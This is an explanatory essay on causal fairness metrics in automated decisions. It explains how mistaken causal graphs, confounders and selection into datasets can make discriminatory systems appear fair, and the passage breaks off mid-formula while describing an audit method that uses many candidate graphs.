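# Fairwashing by a wrong causal graph: how mistaken causal assumptions make fairness metrics give false assurance

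## Causal graphs, fairness metrics and the meaning of fairwashing

Causal fairness metrics measure discrimination in automated decisions such as lending, hiring and bail. They compare the decision a person received with the one that person would have received if their race, sex or other protected attribute (a trait on which decisions should not discriminate) had been different. Nobody can observe the second decision, so analysts compute it from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly cause which. Analysts have to supply much of that graph themselves, and a mistake in it can make a discriminatory system score as fair. Machine learning researchers use the word "fairwashing" for making an unfair system appear fair, though they first applied it to deliberate deception rather than mistakes.

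Suppose a university rejects Ana, a woman who applied for graduate study in a humanities department. To decide whether it would have treated her the same if she were a man, we first have to say what her sex had already caused by the time she applied. We could change only the sex recorded on her form, which compares her with a man who applied to the same department. But if growing up as a girl steered her away from science, a male Ana might have applied to a science department, where places may be easier to get. The university's records don't show which department she would have chosen as a man, so picking the right comparison requires an assumption about what sex causes.

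### Graphs, equations and missing arrows

Ana's case needs three variables: sex (A), department (D) and the admission decision (Y). In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) draw arrows from sex to department, from department to decision, and directly from sex to decision. Department and decision are both descendants of sex because following the arrows forward from sex leads to them. Department is also a mediator, a variable through which the protected attribute affects the outcome. A confounder is a common cause of two variables. For example, good schooling might lead applicants to choose science and also improve their chances of admission. If the university has no record of schooling, schooling is a hidden confounder.

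A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, with a noise term for whatever nobody has measured. In one version of the admissions example, with A = 1 for men and D = 1 for science, the equations are:

D = 1 if U_D < 0.5 + 0.2A, and otherwise 0

Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + 0.7D, and otherwise 0

Each noise term is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. U_D stands for a person's own leaning (low values favour science) and U_Y for the impression they leave at interview (low is good). So half of the women and 70% of the men apply to science, which admits 80% of its applicants, while the humanities admit 10% of theirs. Sex does not appear in the equation for the decision, so the admissions office ignores it.

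The graph can still include the arrow from sex to decision, because an arrow only permits an influence, which may turn out to be zero. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim because it rules the influence out, which is why Plečko and Bareinboim locate a graph's assumptions in its missing arrows. Readers can easily overlook these assumptions because the diagram shows only the arrows that are present. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causal Humility* that a mechanism's absence from a graph is no evidence of its absence from the world. They want auditors to write that a particular analysis identified no pathway from race to the outcome, rather than that race has no effect on it. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* that ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs without loops, and give this as a reason not to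 expect anyone to specify the right one by hand.

An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. This differs from selecting people who already have that value, since they may differ in other ways too. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, illustrate this with a linear model in which Z causes both A and Y, and A also causes Y. If every coefficient is 1 and the noise terms have equal variance, people whose A is one unit higher have a Y that is 1.5 units higher on average, but raising A by one unit through an intervention raises Y by only 1. The confounder Z accounts for the other half unit.

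Nobody can carry out such an intervention on a person's sex or race, and there is a long-running dispute over whether traits like these are causes at all. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, treat the intervention as shorthand for several more specific changes, some of which are feasible on their own, such as changing the name on a job application. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, prefer to work with the specific changes directly, and separate the trait from proxies for it such as a name or the language someone speaks at home. The difference seems to matter, because a metric based on changing only the name measures a narrower effect than one based on changing everything a person's race has caused.

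### Computing a counterfactual

Given a structural causal model, an analyst can work out what would have happened to one particular person. Valério and colleagues do it for a case that they take from the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A tax authority has a model that predicts fraud from income. Nationality N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, income I runs on a scale from 0 to 1, and the assumed equation is I = 0.5 + 0.2N + U. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, and the model puts his probability of fraud at 0.2. The calculation takes three steps:

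1. Infer the noise term from what is known about Bob: U = 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2.
2. Change the protected attribute, setting N to 0.
3. Recompute everything that follows from it, keeping Bob's noise term: I = 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7.

Textbooks call these steps abduction, action and prediction. The analyst then feeds the income of 0.7 into the fraud model. If the output stays close to 0.2, the model has treated Bob and his immigrant counterpart alike. This comparison depends on the arrow from nationality to income, without which Bob's income would have stayed at 0.9.

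Bob's noise term can be recovered exactly, but Ana's can only be narrowed to ranges. She chose the humanities, so her U_D is above 0.5, and she was rejected, so her U_Y is above 0.1. Setting A to 1 makes Ana male. A man applies to science if his U_D is below 0.7, and there is a 40% chance that Ana's lies between 0.5 and 0.7. In science she would need a U_Y below 0.8 to get in, and the chance of that is 78%, given that hers is above 0.1. If she had still chosen the humanities, she would still have been rejected. The probability that a male Ana would have been admitted is therefore about 31% (40% × 78%), even though the admissions office never looked at anyone's sex.

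These calculations require equations as well as a graph, and Loftus and colleagues show that no experiment can fully test those equations. Suppose a perfect randomised trial finds that half of all people succeed when A is 0, and half when A is 1. A may make no difference to anyone, or it may reverse every result, turning each success into a failure and each failure into a success. The success rates are the same in both cases, but the counterfactuals for any given person are opposite. Kusner and colleagues accept this difficulty and say that analysts should treat such models as provisional and revise them when new measurements contradict them.

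### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues turned this machinery into a definition. Write Ŷ for the prediction or decision, A for the protected attribute, and X for everything else on record about the person. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every possible output y and every alternative value a′ of the protected attribute,

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

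Both sides have the same condition after the bar, which describes the actual person and fixes what one can infer about their noise terms. Only the intervention differs. A←a leaves the attribute at its real value, while A←a′ changes it and lets every descendant change too. The prediction must therefore be the same as it would have been if the person's protected attribute, and everything it causes, had been different.

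They also prove a sufficient condition: a predictor that uses only non-descendants of A is counterfactually fair. Changing A affects only A and its descendants, so every other variable keeps its value through all three steps, as does any function of those variables. Model builders can easily apply this condition when choosing inputs, and auditors can easily check it. Both uses depend entirely on the arrows in the graph, which determine which variables count as descendants.

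The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as Kusner and colleagues show with an insurer that predicts accidents from the colour of people's cars. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively and have no more accidents. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges that group, even if it holds no data on race. It can correct this by including race in its formula. If the preference for red is X = A + U, where A is race and U is aggressiveness, then a formula that uses X − A recovers U, which does not change with A. The formula is counterfactually fair even though it uses race and one of its descendants, because the two influences cancel.

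In practice, this method often leaves too few inputs, because race and sex affect so much of a life that a dataset may hold few or no variables that are not downstream of them. Kusner and colleagues then allow the analyst to postulate hidden variables that race and sex do not affect, and to estimate those from the data. A still stronger option is to write down complete equations and use the leftover error terms as inputs. Each step lets the predictor draw on more information but requires assumptions that are harder to check.

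The standard is also strict. The university fails it in the admissions model because Ana would have had a 31% chance of admission as a man, even though the whole difference comes from her choice of department. Someone who considers that choice the applicant's own will want a metric that separates the paths through which sex can affect the decision.

### Effects, group rates and the case for causal metrics

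The total effect of the protected attribute is its whole causal effect on the outcome. In the admissions model, 59% of applicants would get in if an intervention made them all men, and 45% would if it made them all women, so the total effect is 14 percentage points. The direct effect is the part that does not pass through mediators. If the admissions office treated everyone as a man, but they applied to the departments they would have chosen as women, the admission rate would stay at 45%, so the direct effect is zero. The indirect effect is the part that passes through mediators, which here is the full 14 points, through department. Plečko and Bareinboim connect the direct effect with the American legal doctrine of disparate treatment, which concerns the use of the protected trait itself. The doctrine of disparate impact covers neutral-looking practices that produce unequal outcomes, subject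 to a defence of business necessity.

Demographic parity is a simpler standard that requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). Computing it requires no causal graph, so errors in a graph cannot affect it, but it does not show what caused a gap. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with an imagined lawsuit in which some rejected women sue the university and the women's unscrupulous analysts present the court with a rival model. In that model, department has no effect on admission, and the admissions office gives men a 14-point advantage.

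| Model | Women admitted | Men admitted | Gap | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex affects department, department affects admission | 45% | 59% | 14 points | 0 | 14 points |
| Sex affects admission directly | 10% | 24% | 14 points | 14 points | 0 |

The gap is the same in both models, so a court that sees only the gap cannot tell whether the office ignores sex or decides by it. But the example supports causal graphs less than it might seem to, because the court needs better data more than a theory of causation. Anyone with the department records could tell the models apart, since the science departments admit far more people only in the first.

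Kilbertus and colleagues give the stronger result, using two graphs that can generate exactly the same joint distribution of protected attribute, features, outcome and prediction. In one graph, the protected attribute reaches the prediction only through a variable whose influence the analyst has accepted as legitimate, such as department choice. In the other, it also reaches the prediction by another path. Because the distributions are identical, no criterion that uses the data alone can in general determine whether the objectionable path exists. The construction requires the two mechanisms to match in a special way, so that the data contain independences that the arrows alone would not imply. Causal theorists often rule out such coincidences by assuming faithfulness. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that we should expect them here, because people who design predictors deliberately tune them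 to make influences cancel.

The complaint about group rates continues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), which argues that the standard metrics cannot separate unjustifiable bias from gaps that legitimate, task-relevant features explain. Confounding may also produce part of a gap when the protected attribute and the outcome share a cause, and that part does not reflect any effect of the attribute.

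Causal effects can also mislead, even when the graph is correct, because they are averages. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a start-up where young women are 20 percentage points less likely to get a job than young men, and older men are 20 points less likely than older women. With equal numbers of young and older applicants, the average direct effect of sex is zero, even though the firm discriminates by sex against half of the applicants. Kusner and colleagues had the same worry, which is one reason they defined fairness for each individual rather than on average.

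### Three datasets

Much of the evidence on these metrics comes from the same few datasets. COMPAS is a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and the COMPAS dataset holds court records from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014. Researchers usually use it to predict whether a person reoffended within two years, and they usually examine differences by race. The Adult dataset holds 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. Researchers use it to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, mostly to study differences between women and men. Zanna and colleagues note that the Adult dataset contains no direct record of discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education, any of which could shape income.

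The law school records come from a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They include each student's race, sex, entrance exam score, college grades and first-year law grades. The task is to predict the first-year law grades.

Kusner and colleagues tested their definition on the law school records. They believed that race and sex had affected all the scores and grades, so they had no observed variable to build on. Instead they postulated a hidden variable, the student's knowledge, unaffected by race or sex, and predicted first-year grades from an estimate of it. This was slightly less accurate, with a typical error of 0.929, against 0.873 for a model that used all the variables. A version that used error terms had a typical error of 0.918. To test whether ordinary predictors were counterfactually fair, they assumed that their graph with the hidden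 knowledge variable was the true one and generated the counterfactual students from it. They state this assumption openly, and it is hard to see what else they could have done, but the test measures fairness within a graph and doesn't check whether the graph is right.

### The word "fairwashing"

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues introduced the term "fairwashing" into machine learning in *Fairwashing* (2019). They defined it as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. They had in mind a dishonest company that fears an audit and tries to persuade the auditor that its models are fair when they may not be. Deliberate manipulation of fairness audits has since become an active area of research, according to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025).

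When an analyst leaves out an arrow by honest mistake, calling the result fairwashing extends the word to cover an effect that nobody intended. This use has some precedent in the fair-trade movement. Fairtrade ANZ's *Making sense of fair claims* applies the word to brands that make ethical-sounding claims without clear, independent evidence, which a brand can do in good faith. Zanna and colleagues describe a very similar problem with causal audits without using the word. They are concerned that institutions may give a causal finding more authority than its evidence supports, which can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

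The wider use of "fairwashing" has the drawback of grouping a careful analyst who misjudged one arrow in a causal graph with a company that lied. It is justified by the fact that both produce a false assurance, meaning a favourable audit result that the facts do not support. The auditor's good faith does not help an applicant whom the system treats unfairly. The two cases need different remedies, because fuller access to a company's systems can expose a lie, while an honest mistake about an arrow can go undetected even with complete access to the model, since the mistake is about the world outside it.

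## Derivations: how one wrong arrow changes the verdict

A single missing arrow can bring the measured unfairness of a discriminatory system down to zero. Suppose an employer ranks job applicants by their scores on a test, and the test gives men two points more than equally able women. With A = 1 for men and A = 0 for women, the score is

X = 2A + U

where U stands for everything else that affects the score and has no connection with sex. The employer uses the score as it stands, so the predictor is Ŷ = X. An auditor who believes that the test is neutral draws no arrow from A to X.

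The auditor's model treats the score as noise alone, so a woman who scored 5 has a noise term of 5, and her score stays at 5 when the auditor changes A to 1. The auditor concludes that her prediction would be the same if she were a man. In truth her U is 5, and as a man she would have scored 2 + 5 = 7. For every applicant, the auditor measures an unfairness of 0, while the true counterfactual prediction differs from the actual one by 2.

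No applicant's record could have changed the auditor's result. Without the arrow, the score counts as a non-descendant of sex, so by the condition Kusner and colleagues proved, any rule that uses only the score passes, whether the employer doubles it, squares it or hires everyone above 6. The missing arrow also makes a fair rule fail. If the employer took two points off each man's score, the predictor would be X − 2A, which equals U and doesn't depend on sex. The auditor, who assumes that X doesn't change with A, would calculate a change of two points and report discrimination.

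Anyone with the records can catch this mistake. A graph with no arrow between A and X, and no common cause of the two, implies that sex and score are statistically independent, yet men in the records average two points more than women. The check needs enough people to rule out chance. If scores have a standard deviation of 5, a two-point gap could easily arise by chance between 20 men and 20 women, but not between 500 of each.

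The gap shows only that sex and score are associated. An auditor could accept this and still deny that sex affects the score, by attributing the gap to a common cause or to how people were selected into the records. The average scores alone can't rule out either explanation.

### Two graphs that fit the same data

The direction of an arrow can be harder to check than its existence. Suppose a lender approves 70% of applicants who have office jobs and 20% of applicants who have manual jobs, and considers nothing else. Let A = 1 for applicants without a disability and A = 0 for applicants with one, C = 1 for an office job and C = 0 for a manual job, and Y = 1 for approval. Among applicants without a disability, 80% have office jobs, against 20% of applicants with one. The chance of approval is 0.2 + 0.5C, so the approval rates of the two groups are

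P(Y = 1 | A = 1) = 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60

P(Y = 1 | A = 0) = 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30

The gap of 0.30 is consistent with two explanations. Employers may have kept disabled people out of office jobs, which makes the job a mediator (A → C → Y). Or manual work may have disabled some workers, which makes the job a confounder (A ← C → Y).

Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, give the formula for the total effect in each case. If C is a mediator, nothing distorts the comparison between the groups, and the total effect is simply the gap:

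P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0) = 0.30

If C is a confounder, the analyst has to compare people who have the same kind of job, and then average over the jobs:

Σ_c [P(Y = 1 | A = 1, C = c) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0, C = c)] × P(C = c) = 0

The result is zero because the lender treats disabled and non-disabled people with the same job alike. The verdict under counterfactual fairness also depends on whether C is a mediator or a confounder. If C is a mediator, many disabled applicants would have had office jobs if they were not disabled, so the lender's rule is unfair to them. If C is a confounder, it is not a descendant of A, so the rule passes.

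These two graphs are Markov equivalent, which means that they imply the same statistical independences. Each implies exactly one: among people with the same kind of job, disability and approval are unrelated. The equivalence follows from the two ways of writing the joint distribution:

P(A) × P(C | A) × P(Y | C) = P(C) × P(A | C) × P(Y | C)

The left side follows the arrows of the mediator graph and the right side those of the confounder graph. The two sides are equal because P(A) × P(C | A) and P(C) × P(A | C) are both the probability of A and C together. Suppose half of the applicants have a disability. In the mediator graph, 80% of the other half have office jobs, so 50% × 80% = 40% of all applicants are non-disabled office workers. In the confounder graph, half of the applicants have office jobs and 80% of those have no disability, which also gives 40%. Every other combination matches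 too, so a larger sample would make the estimates more precise but would not show which graph is right.

The auditor needs information from outside these records. Binkytė and colleagues point out that only background knowledge can direct such arrows, and the order of events is often the most useful kind. Here the auditor could ask when each person became disabled and when they started their current work. The order may well differ between applicants. If half became disabled first and half started their work first, the total effect is 0.15.

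The problem would arise with any probabilities on these two graphs. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) describes searching the causal graphs of fairness datasets for such cases and finding two equivalent graphs with different fairness outcomes.

People may still disagree about fairness when the total effect is zero. Loftus and colleagues would not call the lender unfair if manual work caused the disabilities, because disability would then have no effect on approval. They note that other researchers count this pattern as a "spurious" form of discrimination. They suggest that people who find the result unfair should also treat the common cause, here manual work, as a protected attribute.

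### What each kind of error does

An error in the causal graph can hide discrimination or make it appear where there is none, depending on where the error is and how the predictor uses the variables.

| Error | When it hides discrimination | When it invents discrimination | Can the audited records reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing arrow | The predictor uses a variable that the protected attribute secretly affects | The predictor already corrects for that effect | Often, because the graph implies an independence that the records contradict |
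| Reversed arrow | The auditor draws a mediator as a confounder | The auditor draws a confounder as a mediator | Not when the two graphs are Markov equivalent |
| Hidden confounder | Its influence offsets the effect of the protected attribute | Its influence looks like an effect of the protected attribute | Usually not |
| Conditioning on a common effect | The auditor compares only people who match on it | The records contain only people selected by it | Usually not |

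*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) describes hidden confounding as a common way to get a causal model wrong. Suppose childhood poverty raises the risk of disability and also lowers people's credit scores. An auditor with no record of poverty would attribute the whole difference in scores to disability, and might accuse a lender of discrimination even if it ignores disability. Age can instead hide discrimination, since older people are more likely to have a disability and also tend to have longer credit histories. If a lender takes 10 points off disabled applicants, and their greater age adds 10 points on average, the two groups have equal average scores. An auditor who doesn't know the applicants' ages will then find no discrimination. Sensitivity analysis can estimate how strong a hidden confounder must be to overturn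 a verdict.

Conditioning on a common effect is a less obvious source of error. If two things both influence a third, they become associated among people who are alike in the third, even when they are unrelated in general. Loftus and colleagues give the example of police who search people for drugs. Suppose two racial groups use drugs at the same rate. The police stop everyone in one group, but in the other they stop only people who behave suspiciously, which drug users do more often. The police records will then show a higher rate of drug use in the second group, because being stopped depends on both race and behaviour, and the records cover only people who were stopped. An analyst who treats the records as a sample of everyone will conclude that race affects drug use. Loftus and colleagues show that no analysis of those records alone can distinguish this case from one in which race really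 does affect drug use.

Conditioning can also conceal a difference. *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicts salaries from race, education and suburb, and applies it to six highly educated people. Two white people and one black person live in suburb A, and the model predicts that they earn more than $50,000. One white person and two black people live in suburb B, and the model predicts that they earn less. An auditor who compares black and white people with the same education and suburb finds identical predictions and calls the model fair. If the auditor ignores suburb, the model predicts the higher salary for two of the three white people but only one of the three black people.

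Xu and colleagues explain this by calling suburb a common effect of race and salary. That is true of the salaries people actually earn, but the model uses suburb as an input, so suburb affects the predicted salary and works more like a mediator between race and the prediction. The comparison hides the difference on either reading. This confusion is common, and *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) warns against assuming that a prediction has the same causal graph as the outcome it predicts. In its example, gender affects the height of basketball players, height affects their position on court, and position affects how many points they score. Gender has no direct arrow to points scored. But a model trained on gender, height and position may use all three, so the graph of its predictions needs a direct arrow from gender, which an auditor who copies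 the graph of the real game would leave out.

### Errors that carry into training

Developers use causal graphs to build predictors as well as to audit them, and then a wrong arrow affects the decisions themselves. Ma, Zhang and Guo (2023), in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, work through an example in which race (A) affects education (X₁), education affects salary (Y), and salary affects the type of car a person buys (X₂). With U for an unmeasured influence and each ε for random noise, the true equations are:

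X₁ = A + U + ε₁

Y = X₁ + ε_Y

X₂ = Y + ε₂

A developer wants to predict salary with the formula Ŷ = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + w_A A. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises education by 1, which raises salary by 1, which raises the car variable by 1. The prediction therefore changes by w₁ + w₂ + w_A. To train a fair predictor, the developer can add a penalty equal to the size of that change, which pushes the sum of the three weights towards zero.

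If the developer reverses one arrow and assumes that the car affects the salary, nothing in the developer's graph affects the choice of car. The car variable then stays fixed when race changes, and the penalty becomes |w₁ + w_A|, which does not restrain w₂. A predictor that relies entirely on the car, Ŷ = X₂, incurs no penalty, although its true counterfactual change is 1. Leaving out the arrow from race to education has an even larger effect, because the developer then treats both education and car as unaffected by race. The penalty becomes |w_A|, and training only discourages the direct use of race.

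Ma and colleagues think a developer could easily miss the arrow from race to education if one racial group makes up only a tenth of the data. As in the employer's test, a real difference may be hard to distinguish from chance when a group has few people.

They then trained predictors on simulated data with four racial groups, using both the true graph and the wrong ones. They measured unfairness as the distance between the predictions for the same people under different races. One standard method had an unfairness of 3.79 when arrows around the car variable were reversed, compared with 3.07 with the true graph. When the arrow from race to education was missing, unfairness between the two largest groups rose by 13%, from 1.10 to 1.24. It rose by 42%, from 2.55 to 3.62, between the largest group and a small group in which race had a stronger effect on education.

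The predictors trained with the reversed arrows were also slightly more accurate, with a typical error of 1.30, compared with 1.34 for those trained with the true graph. The car variable carries information about salary, but the true graph limits its use because some of that information comes from race. A developer who chose between the two graphs by accuracy would have picked the one with the reversed arrows.

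Ma and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need a graph, and it beat both standard methods on fairness in the test with reversed arrows. But they acknowledge that counterfactual fairness is impossible in principle without any causal model, and their method keeps some general assumptions, including that no other variable causes the protected attribute. They also tested the method on the law school and Adult records, but they could measure fairness there only by assuming that published graphs were correct.

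### Wrong arrows and disputed paths

These errors are all factual, but people who agree on every arrow can still reach opposite verdicts, because a graph doesn't show which paths are acceptable. In the university admissions model, men have a 14-point advantage that runs entirely through choice of department. One auditor might regard that choice as the applicant's own and report no discrimination. Another might regard it as the result of how girls grow up and report 14 points of discrimination. Both have the right graph and numbers, so more records of who applied where wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

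Zanna and colleagues insist on separating this kind of disagreement from uncertainty about hidden confounders or the direction of arrows. Better data may reduce that uncertainty, but it is partly a moral question whether education, for example, is a legitimate qualification or a proxy for accumulated disadvantage, and the answer may depend on the use.

Tang and colleagues compare two cases with the same causal graph, A → B → C. In the first, gender affects a basketball player's height, which affects their position on court, and few people would object to this. In the second, nationality affects a person's favourite colour, which affects whether they drive recklessly. They suggest that the second path could be morally objectionable even though the graph is the same.

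A moral judgement can turn into a factual error if someone draws the causal graph of the world as it ought to be. Tang and colleagues imagine an analyst who thinks height should not determine a player's position and therefore removes the arrow from height to position. The new graph may reasonably describe an ideal league, but it doesn't describe how the present data arose. An auditor who used it to measure discrimination today would leave out the influence the analyst objected to.

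It may make little difference to an applicant whether a favourable audit rests on a wrong arrow or on a generous moral judgement about which paths are acceptable, but the wrong arrow is harder for readers to dispute. They can dispute the moral judgement without data as soon as the auditor states it. To dispute the arrow, they need evidence about the world, which they often don't have.

### Selection into the dataset

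Many causal fairness methods make two assumptions that seem harmless. The noise terms in the model are independent, and nothing causes the protected attribute or shares a hidden cause with it. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, show that together these imply a much stronger condition, called ignorability. Write X(a) for the value X would take if the protected attribute were set to a. Ignorability requires

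X(a) to be independent of A, for every a

If A is sex and X is an exam score, ignorability means that the men's actual scores have the same distribution as the scores the women would have had as men. The calculations for Ana and Bob both relied on this assumption. In a trial, researchers can satisfy it by assigning the treatment at random, so that the treated and untreated groups are alike beforehand. Fairness datasets have no such randomisation, yet Fawkes and colleagues found that almost all the published models they looked at assumed ignorability, explicitly or implicitly.

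Fawkes and colleagues take law school applicants as their main example. For ignorability to hold, every man who applied would have had to attend college and sit the entrance exam if he had been born female. These men would also have had to score, on average, like the women who did apply. They doubt this, because a society that discourages women from careers in law would have discouraged some of these men too if they had been born female. They add that in the 1950s, when many women had little access to higher education, most of the men at college would probably not have gone if they had been women.

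Suppose exam scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 among both men and women, and sex has no effect on anyone's score. Men apply to law school if they score above 50. Women face more discouragement and apply only if they score above 70. The median score is then 75 among male applicants and 85 among female applicants.

An analyst who sees only the applicants, and assumes ignorability, will conclude that being female raises scores. If the model also keeps each person's rank, it matches a woman who scored 85 with a man who scored 75, and a woman who scored 80 with a man who scored about 67. The school could pass the analyst's test by admitting the top half of each sex, meaning women above 85 and men above 75. The woman who scored 80 and her supposed male counterpart are both rejected, so the analyst certifies the rule as fair. But sex has no effect on scores, so as a man she would still have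 scored 80 and would have been admitted. The analyst would also have reported a single cut-off of 75 for everyone as biased towards women, although that rule is fair.

The graph could be correct for the whole population. The error is using it for data that include only applicants. Application is a common effect of sex and scores, so this selection creates an association between sex and ability that the population doesn't have.

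Fawkes and colleagues ask analysts who assume ignorability to justify one of three claims. The first is that the data cover the whole population, as a census does. The second is that selection does not depend on both the protected attribute and the other variables, as when researchers sample people at random. The third is that selection depends on both in a way that happens to balance out exactly, which they think is hard to argue for. The first two claims are clearly false for law school applications.

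Sometimes the records are enough to disprove the assumption. A woman in the population is only about 48% as likely as a man to appear in the Adult dataset. If ignorability held among the people in the dataset, each woman's chance of inclusion would be about 48% of what it would be if she were a man, so it could not exceed about 48%. But the compilers included everyone in the census data who met certain fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100 a year, so a woman in the census data who met the rules was certain to be included. Therefore no model with independent noise and an uncaused sex variable can give the right counterfactuals for the Adult records. Fawkes and colleagues stress that a dataset that passes this test may still violate the assumption.

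They start from the premise that sex is close to random in the general population. They don't assume the same of race, because a child's race is correlated at birth with the family's education, income and neighbourhood. Ignorability is therefore doubtful for race even before anyone selects the data.

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, defends the original definition against part of this criticism. Silva, who helped write that definition, recommends the paper by Fawkes and colleagues and agrees that selection bias is extremely important. But he denies that counterfactual fairness requires ignorability or an uncaused protected attribute. Analysts who find those assumptions implausible can drop them, though they then face a harder modelling problem. He seems right about the definition, but his defence does little to help users of published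 models that make these assumptions.

The two sides also disagree about an applicant with a severe disability that halves the time they can study. Fawkes and colleagues say that someone who reaches law school despite this is probably exceptional, but that the usual models would treat them as average. Silva replies that if the disability never improves anyone's grades, a sensible counterfactually fair predictor must rate this applicant at least as highly as a non-disabled applicant with the same grades. His proof holds, but it allows the two ratings to be equal. If only exceptional disabled people apply, their grades may match everyone else's, and a model fitted to applicants may estimate that the disability has no effect. It would then rate the two applicants equally and give the disabled applicant no credit for overcoming the obstacle.

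### Whether equal group rates would catch a wrong graph

Demographic parity needs no causal graph, so it might seem a good way to catch a wrong one. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are nearly the same. If they were, auditors could check counterfactual fairness by comparing group rates, without a causal graph.

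Half of the claim is fairly safe. A counterfactually fair predictor that uses only hidden factors unrelated to the protected attribute must give the same distribution of predictions in every group, so unequal group rates would prove that a predictor is not counterfactually fair. Rosenblatt and Witter offer this as a simple check, and *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) contains a similar proof for graduate admissions models without confounding. The check catches several of the errors above, including those in the employer's test, where men score two points higher on average, and the salary model, where two thirds of white people and one third of black people get the high prediction.

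However, the test assumes there is no confounding or selection, and these are causal assumptions too. The lender approves 60% of non-disabled applicants and 30% of disabled ones. These unequal rates correctly point to unfairness if disability kept people out of office jobs. But if manual work caused the disabilities, the lender's rule is counterfactually fair and still fails the test. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing the direction of the arrow between disability and occupation.

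The other half of the claim is that any predictor with equal group rates can count as counterfactually fair. Rosenblatt and Witter prove this by declaring the predictor's output to be the estimate of a hidden variable. Because the group rates are equal, this variable is unrelated to the protected attribute, so a new predictor that returns it unchanged is counterfactually fair within the model. They acknowledge that they choose the causal model themselves, and they cite earlier work showing that the result fails once someone else has fixed the model.

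Silva objects that naming a number computed from a predictor's output doesn't make it a cause of anything. He adds that an adversary could just as easily choose a model that fits the data and makes the same predictor unfair. For auditing, the theorem is perhaps most useful as a warning, because it implies that anyone free to choose the causal model can certify as fair any predictor with equal group rates.

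Silva's main counterexample needs only one arrow, from A to X, and everyone can agree on it. Compare two equations:

X = A + ε

X = A + ε_A

In the first equation each person has one noise term, which they keep if their protected attribute changes. In the second they have a separate noise term for each value of the attribute. Let each noise term follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between a person's ε₀ and ε₁. The predictor Ŷ = X − A has the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity whichever equation is true. Under the first equation it equals ε and is counterfactually fair. Under the second, changing a person's attribute replaces ε₀ with ε₁, and the standard deviation of the resulting change is

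√(2(1 − ρ))

If ρ = 1, nobody's prediction changes, but if ρ = 0.5, the typical change is 1, as large as the spread of the predictions. Even a perfect experiment can't measure ρ, so this is a worse problem than the lender's arrow, which the auditor could at least investigate by asking when people became disabled. Silva concludes that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions, such as a single shared noise term.

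Selection can even make a demographic parity test appear to confirm the wrong causal model. Fawkes and colleagues prove that, when ignorability holds in the population but fails in the selected data, some predictors that are truly counterfactually fair will violate parity in that data. In the law school example, the fair rule, a single cut-off of 75, admits 50% of the male applicants and 83% of the female applicants, so it fails the parity test. The unfair rule admits exactly half of each group and passes. An auditor who used group rates to check the analyst's causal model would find that the two agreed and approve the rule that rejects a woman with a score of 80 and admits a man with 76.

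## Simulations: audits tested where the true graph is known

In a simulation, researchers write the equations that generate the data, so they know which variables cause which. They also know every simulated person's noise terms, so they can compute each person's true counterfactual, which nobody can do for real people. This makes simulation the cleanest way to test an audit. Researchers can build a system that discriminates, give the auditor a wrong graph, and see whether the audit still finds the discrimination.

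Ma and colleagues used simulated data to study training. Other researchers have kept the predictor fixed and changed only the auditor's graph.

### Auditing with many graphs at once

An auditor often knows a few things about the causal graph, such as that a person's job cannot have caused their sex, without being able to draw the rest. Valério and colleagues designed an audit for this situation. The auditor states the known facts as constraints and leaves the rest to causal discovery, which means algorithms that infer possible causal graphs from data. The audit has four steps:

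1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the training records, allowing repeats, so that some people appear twice and others not at all. Do this many times.
2. Run the discovery algorithm on each sample. It can't tell Markov equivalent graphs apart, so it returns a whole class of them, and the auditor keeps every graph in the class.
3. For each graph, fit the equations and compute a counterfactual version of each person, using the same three steps as for Bob.
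4. Give the counterfactual people to the model and count how many decisions switch.

Each graph yields its own count, so the audit reports the average count and an interval that contains the counts from 95% of the graphs. A wide interval means the verdict depends on which graph is right.

The method also measures how much the graphs disagree. If an arrow appears in a share p of the graphs, its entropy is

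H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

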